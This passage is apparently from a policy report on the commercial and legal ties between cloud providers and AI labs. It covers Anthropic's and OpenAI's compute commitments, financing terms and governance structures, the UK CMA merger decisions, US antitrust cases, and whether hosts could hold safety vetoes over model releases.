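The 48% figure for 2026 covers six months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), and the 44% that Lichtenberg took from the later prospectus covers nine. Together they imply that the share of revenue coming through cloud firms fell over the summer. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of the year (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*) and $16.8 billion in the third quarter (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). On those numbers, about $7.8 billion came through cloud firms in the first half and about $6.7 billion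 in the third quarter alone, roughly 40% of that quarter's revenue. Sales through cloud firms were still growing, but Anthropic's direct sales were growing faster.

The cloud firms charge for this service. In 2025 Anthropic made about $2.16 billion of sales through Amazon and Google. Reuters calculated from a confidential draft of the filing that Anthropic paid them about $351 million for distribution, or 16 cents per dollar of sales. The $160,000 resale fee in the example of the million-dollar customer is based on this rate. 龙's Chinese account of the Reuters report, *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, adds that the cloud firms also collect customers' payments. At the end of 2025 customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and Amazon and Google were collecting 60% of it, up from 42% a year earlier. A dispute with either firm could delay money that Anthropic had already earned.

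Anthropic counts the customer's whole payment as its own revenue and treats the cloud firm's cut as a marketing cost, because it considers itself the principal in the sale, the party responsible for the price and the service. OpenAI reportedly told investors and staff that this method inflated Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Deducting the fees would lower the 2025 share from 47% to about 43%. The accounting method doesn't affect who can watch for misuse. Anthropic may be the principal for a sale on Bedrock, but Amazon still runs the service and processes the prompts.

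### Does a host starve its rival of chips?

Anthropic warned investors that relying on a few partners could create conflicts of interest and reduce its access to computing. It also said that cloud firms can see its prices and commercial terms, which may influence how they allocate capacity and how hard they promote its products. A cloud firm with a rival model could use the same information to undercut Anthropic or identify which of its customers are worth pursuing.

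Companies list every harm they can think of in a prospectus, partly so that investors cannot sue them later for keeping quiet, so a warning in one is weak evidence that any cloud firm has held back chips. The FTC's staff found that chips were scarce enough that hosts had to choose between customers. One cloud firm complained internally that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share, and in 2023 another document described a growing number of start-ups that the firm could not serve. The favoured customers were probably big partners such as Anthropic, and the firms that went without were small. The published evidence fits hosts rationing chips by customers' size and contracts better than it fits hosts denying chips to competitors, although a host that wanted to slow a competitor could easily blame the shortage.

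### Purchases Anthropic cannot cancel

Anthropic has promised the three cloud firms minimum payments that totaled about $269 billion in the October filing. The November 2 amendment raised the total to $276.2 billion, with $121.3 billion going to Google, $110.0 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Google's share is about 40 times the minimum that FTC staff listed less than two years earlier. The total equals about four years of revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter 2026 sales rate.

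*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agreements run to 2033 with Microsoft and Google and to 2036 with Amazon, and that Anthropic owes the minimum payments "regardless of actual usage". Anthropic can end an agreement only if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach, though it can also cancel capacity that Microsoft never delivers. Its deals with SpaceXAI, the SpaceX subsidiary that rents it Nvidia chips, are much easier to leave. They could cost up to $120.5 billion, but either side can end them on 90 days' notice after an initial period that ends in early 2027.

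Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts these commitments with the lab's own sales. Anthropic has promised its suppliers at least $475 billion in total for cloud computing, and as much as $750 billion including chip leases, while many of its customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. A lab in this position needs steady growth. If it delayed a model for six months because of a worrying test, its revenue might stall while it still owed these payments.

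The lock-in also weakens a lab's threat to leave. A lab that dislikes its host's demands can buy chips elsewhere, but it still has to pay the first host. Anthropic's defence is that it has several hosts and had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before it sold any shares to the public. Sean also points out that the lab pays only as suppliers deliver capacity. A cloud firm that withheld machines would not be paid for them.

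If a host tried to stop a dangerous training run by withholding computing it had promised, the lab could call this a breach of contract. An uncured breach is the one event that frees Anthropic from the contract, so the host would risk losing tens of billions of dollars in guaranteed orders unless the agreement allowed it to suspend service for safety reasons. Zinner's account of the agreements mentions no such exception, but they may contain one, since suppliers often reserve the right to suspend customers who break their usage rules.

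### Money with conditions, shares without votes

Amazon and Google also finance Anthropic, and they tie some of the money to its growth. Google bought about $10.0 billion of non-voting shares under an agreement signed in March 2026 and offered up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic can request until December 2030. Access to that money depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months, and Google can defer it if revenue is below set targets. Amazon bought about $5.0 billion of the same shares and offered up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Amazon's quarterly report lists $18 billion invested in Anthropic, according to EconoTimes.

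A lab that slowed down for safety reasons could miss both kinds of target. Neither firm needs to object to the delay, because the agreement already makes delay costly. The pressure is probably modest for now. Anthropic told investors that it had exceeded Google's revenue targets in the past. It had drawn none of the $20 billion by the end of June, and the stock sale has since raised far more than both offers combined. The conditions would put much more pressure on a lab that was short of cash.

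Amazon also has leverage over Anthropic through $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans. These were supposed to convert into shares, but that would have pushed Amazon's ownership above a 12% limit. When the loans fall due, Amazon can take repayment in cash or deduct the debt from what it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements. Google's ownership has a similar limit of 14.99%. Each firm can waive its own limit, so the limits protect Anthropic only as long as the investors choose to keep them.

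Ownership on this scale still brings the cloud firms almost no formal power. Their shares are mainly in Class N, which has no vote except where the law requires one. Anthropic's registration statement divides control among people who hold other special classes of stock:

| Class of stock | Holders | Power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ordinary investors | One vote per share |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | No vote; usually becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |
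| F | The seven founders, through a company | 50.1% of the vote on matters put to stockholders generally |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) kept this arrangement. The trust is meant to consist of people with no financial interest in the company who help it balance profit against its stated public purpose. But Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks like a good governance body but not a safety body. Under either reading, Amazon and Google cannot vote to install or remove a chief executive, even a reckless one.

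Cloud firms could lose a great deal on their shares in AI labs. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Amazon's convertible notes, loans that turn into a fixed number of shares, were worth $152.8 billion at the offering price. If Anthropic's share price fell by 1%, Amazon would lose about $1.5 billion on paper, more than four times what it and Google together earned from distributing the lab's models in 2025. In the example of the million-dollar customer, the shares were the smallest of the host's three losses because one account hardly affects the lab's value. In a decision about a whole model, they would be the largest. Amazon therefore has good reason to worry about both a release that goes badly wrong and a late one.

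### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft began with tighter terms than either of Anthropic's backers. It became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in July 2019, an arrangement the two companies confirmed in January 2023, and built a supercomputer that only OpenAI could use. In return it got broad rights to the lab's technology and a share of profits, capped at $92 billion according to press reports. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the lab's chief executive, Sam Altman. Before he returned, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI vanished, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation".

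OpenAI's published description of its structure excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI) from Microsoft's licence and other commercial terms. It defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, and OpenAI's non-profit board would decide when the lab had reached it. In theory, the board could have withheld the most powerful systems from Microsoft. But a great deal of money also depended on this technical judgment, so OpenAI stood to gain from announcing AGI early and Microsoft from disputing the announcement.

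The companies loosened these terms in stages. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up exclusivity in exchange for a right of first refusal, which required OpenAI to offer it new computing orders before going elsewhere. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised as a public benefit corporation, and Microsoft described the new contract in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*. Microsoft now held about 27% of the company and lost the right of first refusal, while OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 and cover systems built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Microsoft did not define the guardrails in the announcement or say who would judge them.

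The amendment of April 27, 2026 let OpenAI sell through any cloud and made much less money depend on whether it reaches AGI. According to OpenAI's announcement, it will share revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of its technological progress. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.

Microsoft has less control over where OpenAI buys and sells than it had in 2019, and much more money at stake. It does not control the company. OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the board of the business, and a safety committee of the foundation has the formal power to stop a model's release on safety grounds, under commitments that OpenAI made to Delaware's attorney general in 2025. Microsoft's 27% stake did not give it a comparable right.

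### Amazon and OpenAI

Amazon's deal with OpenAI follows the pattern that the FTC's staff described. In November 2025 OpenAI agreed to spend $38 billion on AWS over seven years. In February 2026 the companies announced that OpenAI would spend another $100 billion over eight years and use large amounts of Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, while Amazon would invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Amazon paid $15 billion at the start and made the other $35 billion depend on conditions that the companies did not publish. It has since paid in full, so it can no longer withhold an instalment to influence the lab.

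OpenAI promised to spend almost three dollars with AWS for each dollar that Amazon invested. The choice of chip adds to the lock-in. FTC staff noted that software written for one type of AI chip often has to be rewritten for another, and that Amazon offered its chips only through its own cloud. OpenAI is still less exposed to Amazon than Anthropic is, because it has larger suppliers and started selling through Bedrock only in spring 2026.

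### Votes and dependence

On paper, then, the cloud firms hold little voting power over either lab and considerable economic power over both.

| Pair | Formal power | What the lab has promised to buy | Other holds on the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google–Anthropic | Non-voting shares | At least $121.3 billion | Up to $20 billion of financing tied partly to revenue |
| Amazon–Anthropic | Non-voting shares | At least $110.0 billion | Up to $15 billion of financing tied to capacity; $6.2 billion of loans |
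| Microsoft–Anthropic | Minority shares | At least $44.9 billion | Sells the lab's models |
| Microsoft–OpenAI | About 27% in October 2025; the foundation appoints the board | $250 billion, added in October 2025 | Licence to the lab's models until 2032; share of revenue until 2030 |
| Amazon–OpenAI | Minority shares | $138 billion | The lab's use of Amazon's own chips |

A cloud firm can't easily use a lab's dependence on it for chips and sales to change a single decision. A shareholder with votes can replace a director or insist on another round of tests without disrupting the rest of the business. A supplier has to threaten to cut off chips or sales, and doing either would also hurt the supplier, which has built data centres for the lab and carries its shares at a high value. OpenAI alone brings in about a ninth of Microsoft's revenue. Because both sides would lose, an open confrontation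 is unlikely, and a cloud firm that did influence a lab's safety decisions would probably do so in private meetings, which leave few traces in filings.

### Where the documents are silent about safety

A contract could give a host safety rights, such as the right to see the results of dangerous-capability tests before a release, or to suspend computing without penalty if the lab broke its own safety framework. The published documents describe almost no such rights, but this is weaker evidence of their absence than it seems, because nobody who wrote the documents was looking for them.

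None of the five questions in the FTC's orders mentions safety, but the second asks for documents on the cloud firm's influence over product launches and withdrawals, and on any "governance or oversight rights". Any right to block a dangerous release would have fallen under that question, so the companies would have had to disclose it. FTC staff may then have left it out of their report as irrelevant to competition, or redacted it. The report, the most thorough public study of these partnerships, also omits at least one arrangement for safety oversight between a host and a lab, the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body that Microsoft described in 2023 as reviewing OpenAI's most capable models before release.

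*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the 33 documents that Anthropic attached to its filing in October. They include financing agreements with Amazon and Google, a chip lease and even two office leases, but no agreement under which a cloud firm rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic or resells Claude. Those are the contracts most likely to cover misuse, access to prompts and suspension. Anthropic also blacked out chip prices, Google's revenue targets and the capacity that triggers Amazon's payments in the agreements it did attach. Securities rules allow this when a company treats the information as confidential and considers it immaterial to investors. A safety clause could easily meet that test, since it might never affect the share price.

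The cloud firms' own filings provide little of the missing information. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's November 10 amendment with everything its partners had filed with the US securities regulator that year. Both sides named only four of the 18 relationships, and only one of those four, Amazon's, involved a cloud firm. Even in that case, Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes differed by $15.7 billion.

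## Competition cases about stakes in AI labs

The FTC's staff described most of the rights without saying which cloud firm held them. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) also blacked out parts of its decisions, but it said which cloud firm held which rights over which lab. In 2024 and 2025 it decided five cases about deals between cloud firms and labs. It sent none of them to an in-depth investigation, though in one it found that the cloud firm had a great deal of influence over the lab.

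### What counts as a merger

The CMA can review a deal as a merger under the Enterprise Act 2002 only if it meets three conditions. Two businesses must "cease to be distinct", meaning that one has gained some degree of control over the other. The target's UK turnover must exceed a threshold (£70 million in the 2024 cases), or the two businesses together must supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK, with the deal adding to that share. The CMA must act within four months of the deal or of the main facts becoming known, whichever is later. If a deal meets all three conditions, the CMA assesses whether it would substantially lessen competition.

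Control has three levels. Material influence, the lowest, is the ability to affect a company's policy in a way that matters. De facto control is the ability to decide that policy, and a controlling interest is outright voting control. "Policy" means how the company behaves in its markets, including its strategy and commercial aims. Moving to a higher level can count as a new merger.

| Deal | Decision | Finding on influence | Why the case ended |
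|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Mistral | May 2024 | No material influence | Not a merger |
| Microsoft–Inflection | September 2024 | Microsoft took over the lab's core business | A merger, but no realistic threat to competition |
| Amazon–Anthropic | September 2024 | Left open | Below the turnover and 25% thresholds |
| Google–Anthropic | November 2024 | No material influence | Not a merger |
| Microsoft–OpenAI | March 2025 | High degree of material influence | No recent rise to de facto control |

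### Dependence without votes

Microsoft's deal with Mistral, a French lab, was the smallest. Microsoft bought €15 million of bonds that would convert into less than 1% of the lab's shares, and Mistral agreed to rent computing on Azure and sell its main commercial models there. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) explains that such contracts could give a cloud firm influence even with hardly any shares, if the lab comes to depend on the firm so heavily that the firm can affect its commercial policy. An exclusive contract or a term restricting how the lab sells its technology would suggest such influence. But Azure supplied only a modest part of the computing Mistral had under contract, and Amazon also sold Mistral's models.

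The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) applied the same reasoning to Google in *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). Google had non-voting shares and no seat on Anthropic's board. Anthropic bought most of its computing elsewhere, sold Claude through several channels and kept raising money from other investors. The two companies' staff were in frequent contact, but mostly about technical matters, and the CMA found no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests when setting its commercial policy.

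Google had a right to consult and advise Anthropic's management on "significant business issues". Amazon had the same right, according to the Competition and Markets Authority's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), and could also raise concerns with Anthropic about such issues. Both of Anthropic's main backers therefore had the kind of right that the FTC's staff had described without saying who held it. A worrying test result shortly before a release would seem to qualify as such an issue, but the lab can ignore an investor's advice. In Google's case, the CMA gave this right little weight because other investors had similar rights and might want different things.

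The CMA never decided whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, because Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million and the two companies did not reach a 25% share of supply in any good or service. It did say that the computing contract, the sales agreement and the consultation rights could all contribute to a finding of material influence. Amazon denied having such influence. Anthropic has since outgrown the turnover exemption. The UK raised the threshold to £100 million in 2025, but that is less than 1% of Anthropic's worldwide revenue in the first half of 2026.

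The CMA learned of Google's consultation right in April 2024, while it was examining Amazon's deal. The right was in a side letter that Google and Anthropic first signed in October 2022 and last revised in August 2024. The law firm Weil criticised the CMA for using this unpublished letter to restart the four-month time limit, because the press had widely reported Google's investments in 2023 and the letter apparently made no difference to the outcome. The criticism is reasonable on grounds of legal certainty, but the episode also suggests that a regulator can know about an investment for months without knowing what rights came with it.

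### Microsoft's influence over OpenAI

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened its inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023, weeks after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and then took him back. It suspected that Microsoft's part in his return had given Microsoft more control over OpenAI. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) concludes that Microsoft had held material influence since its first investment in 2019, as Microsoft acknowledged, and had "a high degree" of it by 2025, but still could not decide OpenAI's policy.

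That conclusion left the CMA with no power to act, because the time for reviewing the 2019 deal had run out. The CMA had not investigated at the time because AI was at an early stage and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. When Microsoft told it about a further investment in February 2023, the CMA judged that Microsoft's level of influence had not changed. Only a rise to de facto control would have counted as a new merger. A cloud firm may therefore never face a British merger review if it gains influence over a small lab and that influence stays at the same legal level while the lab becomes one of the most important companies in the world.

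Much of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI came from supplying its computing power. The CMA concluded that control of this supply gave Microsoft "a means to exert significant pressure" on the lab. The description of Microsoft's conduct is redacted, but the published text shows that the conduct made it harder for OpenAI to sell its models and work with some companies that used other clouds. Microsoft also had a say in OpenAI's dealings with third parties. In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about collaborating with a developer whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. However, Microsoft seems to have been content with a deal between OpenAI and Apple.

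OpenAI changed its account during the inquiry. It first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control. In September 2024 it described Microsoft's position over five critical inputs, in wording the CMA redacted, and gave examples of how Microsoft had used that position. By then OpenAI was trying to restructure itself and loosen its ties to Microsoft, so it had a reason to portray Microsoft as overbearing. But Microsoft's internal documents, which the CMA also had, supported the view that Microsoft was using its position to align OpenAI's plans with its own.

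Other evidence showed limits to Microsoft's power. OpenAI raised money from new investors, launched products that competed with Microsoft's and won the right to buy some computing elsewhere. Microsoft never used its right to appoint a director to the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent, and it lost that right in 2023. The board gave Microsoft less than an hour's notice of Altman's dismissal. Microsoft then hired Altman and offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, most of whom had threatened to leave. The CMA thought that Altman might not have returned to OpenAI without this help, but it called Microsoft an influential actor in his return rather than the driver of it.

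The job offers matter for safety because the board they undermined was responsible for OpenAI's public mission. Microsoft had no vote on that board, but it could make the board's decision very hard to sustain because it had enough money and chips to employ the whole company.

ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal* reports that Joel Bamford, the CMA's head of mergers, warned that the outcome concerned jurisdiction and did not clear the partnership of competition concerns. Critics suspected that politics had influenced the decision. Rosa Curling of Foxglove, a campaign group, told the BBC that large technology companies had persuaded the prime minister to "defang our competition regulator", according to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*. The government was pressing regulators to favour growth at the time,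 but the decision's legal reasoning doesn't depend on that pressure, since OpenAI had become less reliant on Microsoft for computing and money during the inquiry.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had already relied on Microsoft's material influence over OpenAI in another case. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost the entire team of Inflection, a lab that made a chatbot called Pi, and licensed its technology. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* treats this as a merger, because a team and its know-how can be the core of an AI business. When calculating Microsoft's share of chatbot use, the CMA counted OpenAI's ChatGPT as a Microsoft product because of that influence, which took the combined share above 25%. The CMA then cleared the deal because Pi had few users and competitors did not regard it as a serious threat.

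On this reasoning, a cloud firm that hired nearly all of a lab's staff in response to a crisis there, as Microsoft offered to do in November 2023, could also face a merger review. Regulators would examine how the hiring affected competition, but not whether the team's safety practices had survived the move.

### A safety veto would count as influence

In its Mistral and Google decisions, the CMA gave the same example of a contract term that would create influence: a requirement that the cloud firm consent to a course of action. A right to block a model's release until it passes certain tests is such a term, so a cloud firm that negotiated one would give the regulator evidence that its investment amounted to a merger.

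This is a modest deterrent, since a well-drafted safety clause might survive a review. But the features that helped Google's case in London, such as non-voting shares and the lack of any power of consent, also leave it unable to stop Anthropic from doing something reckless. An outside evaluator with a contractual veto and no commercial interest in the lab would avoid the problem, because its veto would not bring two businesses together.

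Nobody asked the CMA to weigh that trade-off, and it didn't. In the OpenAI case it worried that Microsoft might restrict competitors' access to leading models, that the partnership might distort the market for AI chips in the cloud, and that two developers of models and chatbots might compete less hard. Safety appears in the decisions mainly as background. The CMA described Anthropic as an "AI safety and research company" and checked whether the trustees who choose some of its directors had worked for Google. It also recorded OpenAI's statement that OpenAI alone decides how to divide resources between research, safety work and products, but it did not assess whether Microsoft's influence made that safety work better or worse. British ministers can intervene in mergers on a few public-interest grounds, such as media plurality and financial stability, but not on grounds of AI safety.

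### Google's shares in the search case

A US Department of Justice case about web search came much closer to separating a cloud firm from a lab. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, partly by paying Apple and others to make its search engine the default. The remedies the department proposed that November included barring Google from owning any interest in companies whose AI products might compete with search, which would have required Google to sell its shares in Anthropic.

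Anthropic objected in February 2025, arguing in a filing quoted in MediaPost's *Anthropic Wants To Weigh In On Google Search Monopoly Fight* that a "forced, expedited sale" could lower its market value and make it harder to raise money. It added that the sale would benefit its larger competitors, including OpenAI and Google's own Gemini, and that Google's AI investments "were never part of this case". JD Supra's *DOJ Scraps Proposal to Require Google to Sell AI Investments* reports that Anthropic also argued that weakening it would cause the same harm to competition that the government wanted to repair.

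On March 7, 2025, the US Department of Justice dropped its proposal to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies. The department's *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs’ Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) says that evidence gathered since November had shown a risk of "unintended consequences in the evolving AI space". The department still worried that Google could use its capital to influence AI companies, so it asked that Google give notice before new investments. Anthropic opposed that too, telling the court in May that the rule would be a "significant disincentive" for Google to invest in smaller AI companies (Godoy, 2025, *Anthropic says DOJ proposal in Google search case could chill AI investment*). Judge Mehta had already denied Anthropic's request to take part in the remedies phase (Perlman, 2025, *Anthropic Can't Weigh In On Google Search Fix*).

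In his September 2025 remedies ruling, Mehta rejected the remaining break-up proposals and refused to require notice of acquisitions, according to *Breakdown, Not Breakup* (2025) by ITIF, a Washington think tank that welcomed the rejection. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), filed that December, bars Google from requiring phone makers to carry its AI products as a condition of licensing its other apps, and limits distribution agreements for those products to one year. It also requires Google to share some search data with competitors, including makers of AI products. None of the judgment's prohibitions mentions Google's shares in AI labs.

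A hurried sale of Google's large block of shares could have harmed Anthropic, which was then a private company. The shares would probably have fetched a poor price, and later investors might have used that price as a guide. This is a good reason to give Google several years to sell, but a weaker reason to let it keep the shares. On March 3, 2025, while the proposal still stood, Anthropic announced that it had raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $61.5 billion. The proposal did not stop the lab from raising money, though the investors may have expected the proposal to fail. Anthropic's shares now trade on Nasdaq, where Google could sell a large holding gradually.

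The effect of a forced sale on safety oversight is harder to predict. Without shares, a host has slightly more to gain from shutting out the lab's customers, as the example of the million-dollar customer showed. Google would also have had less to lose from a disaster at Anthropic, and less reason to excuse one. The sale would have ended Google's role as a shareholder, which gives it hardly any formal power. Google would still have supplied chips, sold Claude and competed through Gemini, and Anthropic would still have depended on it and owed it the promised payments.

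The notice rule might have been more useful to overseers than the sale. American merger-reporting rules apply mainly to voting shares, so a company can often buy billions of dollars of non-voting stock without telling the government first. The notice rule was meant to reveal deals like Google's purchase of such shares in Anthropic in March 2026. But officials would have reviewed that purchase for its effect on competition in search. The department's summary is about choice, price, innovation and free speech, and the judgment's safeguards protect users' privacy and data. The arguments MediaPost and Godoy report from Anthropic, which describes its mission in terms of safety, are also about money and competition.

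### Inquiries into whole cloud markets

When merger law does not cover a partnership, a regulator can still study the surrounding market, as the CMA did in a separate investigation of cloud services. Its provisional report of January 2025, cited in its OpenAI decision, found that Microsoft and Amazon were among the largest providers in highly concentrated UK markets. It also found that all three cloud firms had strong positions in renting out AI chips. Managed model services had become a key way for labs to reach customers, although the choice of models was not yet a strong reason for customers to prefer one cloud over another.

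In July 2025 the investigation's final decision recommended that the CMA prioritise examining whether Amazon and Microsoft have "strategic market status" in cloud services. That status would let the CMA impose rules on a firm's conduct without waiting for a merger.

In November 2025, the European Commission opened two inquiries into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should count as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act even though they fall below the Act's usual size thresholds. It aimed to complete both in about 12 months, by late 2026. A further inquiry concerns whether the Act's rules suit cloud computing. In the United States, Bloomberg reported in November 2024 that the FTC had opened a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft that covered cloud computing, software licensing and AI. In March 2025, Bloomberg reported that the investigation was continuing under the agency's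 new leadership.

Neither the British recommendation nor the two European gatekeeper inquiries covers Google, which has a smaller general cloud business. But Google has the strongest models of its own among the three firms, so it has the most to gain from favouring them over Claude or GPT. Regulators chose their targets by the size of each business and how hard it is for customers to switch clouds. These measures are sensible for storage and ordinary computing, but poor for judging which host has the greatest conflict of interest over AI.

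Rules on conduct could help or harm safety. A lab could complain to officials if its host degraded its service and used safety as a pretext. But a host with a real safety concern would also have to defend its decision to them, and might hesitate to cut off a customer quickly.

### When competitors agree to slow down

Competition authorities usually worry that cloud firms will hold labs back for commercial reasons. Competition law can also make it risky for the companies to jointly limit their own AI work for safety reasons.

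On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Of the three cloud firms, only Google is a defendant.

The subscribers have to prove an agreement, and executives who say similar things in public have not necessarily made one. American courts also generally protect companies that jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition. Much of what the leaders said was such a request, but this protection would not cover private promises to delay particular models.

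If the companies did make such promises, good intentions might not be a legal defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. The US Department of Justice cited the same case against Google, but on the question of how far a remedy may go. Courts do let industries agree on technical standards when the process is fair, and an agreement among labs to run the same test for dangerous abilities looks like such a standard. An agreement to release nothing for three months looks more like a cut in output, whatever the reason.

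Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, the Associated Press reports, whereas Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would harm consumers less than an exemption if the companies abused it, because the companies could still be liable for agreeing on prices or output. It would also protect the companies less, since private plaintiffs can sue over conduct that an agency has said it will tolerate.

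Cloud firms would need that guidance as much as labs do. Microsoft, Amazon and Google each deal with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a host that discussed one lab's release date with the other could become the channel for an unlawful agreement between them. A host runs little antitrust risk when it bans a customer on its own judgment, but three hosts that agree to ban the same customer risk a claim that they organised a boycott, even if they only want to stop someone whom one of them has caught writing malware.

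## Platform cases in which safety justified restricting a rival

No authority in the partnership cases had to decide whether a host had restricted a lab for safety or for profit, but courts and regulators have had to decide a very similar question about Apple. Apple controls what people can install on an iPhone and competes with many of the companies whose apps it admits. Amazon is another useful comparison, because European officials and several economists have studied how its online shop treats the independent sellers it competes with.

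### Apple's reasons for controlling the App Store

Epic Games makes the popular video game Fortnite and runs its own online store for games. To reach iPhone users, it had to accept Apple's standard contract. Apple allowed apps onto the phone only through its App Store, after reviewing them. It required developers to use its payment system for purchases inside an app, and usually kept 30%. It also forbade them to point users to other ways of paying. In August 2020 Epic switched on hidden code that let Fortnite players avoid Apple's payment system. Apple removed the game the same day, and Epic sued.

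Apple defended its control of distribution and payments largely on grounds of security and privacy. The Ninth Circuit's appeal ruling, *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple, Inc.* (2023), describes the evidence. In surveys, between 50% and 62% of iPhone owners and between 76% and 89% of iPad owners said that security and privacy mattered to their choice of device. Epic's own chief executive testified that he had chosen an iPhone partly for that reason. The evidence that Apple's rules worked was weaker. The trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, found "some evidence" that Mac computers, which accept software from anywhere, had more malware than iPhones. She also had an outside report of higher malware rates on Android phones, and anecdotes about human reviewers catching attacks that automatic scans had missed.

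American courts judge most restrictions of this kind under the "rule of reason", in which the burden of proof shifts between the two sides. The plaintiff first has to show harm to competition, and Epic did, partly by showing that Apple's operating margin on the store had exceeded 75% for years. The defendant then has to give a genuine reason why the restriction helps competition. Gonzalez Rogers accepted Apple's security reasons as genuine, and the Ninth Circuit agreed. The plaintiff can still win by proving that a substantially less restrictive method would be "virtually as effective" without costing much more. If the plaintiff can't prove this, the court weighs the harm against the benefit, though the Ninth Circuit expected that step to change few results.

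Epic's alternative was notarization, which Apple already used on the Mac. A developer can send a program to Apple for a malware scan and then distribute it anywhere, and programs that Apple has not scanned carry a warning. The judges rejected this for the iPhone because it left out human reviewers, who can notice that a noughts-and-crosses game has no reason to ask for health data. They also considered a version in which Apple's staff would review every app and the developer could then sell it through any app store. They wrote that this version would "clearly" protect users as well as the existing rules did, but they rejected it because Epic had not explained how Apple would collect payment for the technology that developers use.

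The security argument justified Apple's review of apps, but Apple kept its store exclusive for a commercial reason. A cloud firm could likewise confuse safety testing with commercial control. It may have good grounds to insist on testing a lab's model, but those grounds don't entitle it to decide where else the lab sells the model or at what price.

The payment rule had even weaker support. Gonzalez Rogers concluded that opening payments to other companies would harm security, but she had also found that Apple had not shown its process was any different from theirs. The Ninth Circuit said in a footnote that these findings were hard to reconcile, but it did not resolve the conflict because Epic's proposal failed anyway on the question of Apple's compensation.

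The American Antitrust Institute, which favours strong enforcement, called the "virtually as effective" standard relatively onerous and noted that an alternative Apple already used on its own computers had failed it. The digital-rights group EFF (2022) had told the court that Apple applied its rules so inconsistently that its security argument deserved no weight. That goes too far, since a company can care about security and still enforce its rules badly. But inconsistent enforcement does protect users less, which reduces the benefit the company can claim for its restriction.

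### Whose safety counts

Epic also argued that security was a social goal and had no place in an antitrust defence. The court disagreed, reasoning that Apple was competing on quality by offering customers the security they wanted. It distinguished Apple from the engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding in the name of public safety, because the association's members had agreed among themselves to stop competing, while Apple had set rules for its own product. A host that removes a model on its own judgment is in Apple's position.

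The court's reasoning is less helpful to a host when the people at risk are not its customers. The judges reasoned that people could choose an iPhone for its tight security or an Android phone if they cared more about price. But the victims of malware written with a lab's model had no say in which cloud the malware's author used. A host could still argue that banks prefer a cloud that ejects criminals. That argument works reasonably well for fraud and malware but poorly for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, because nearly all the benefit of removing the model goes to people who are not the host's customers. American antitrust law may therefore give hosts the weakest defence for the restrictions that benefit the public most.

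### Warnings as a commercial weapon

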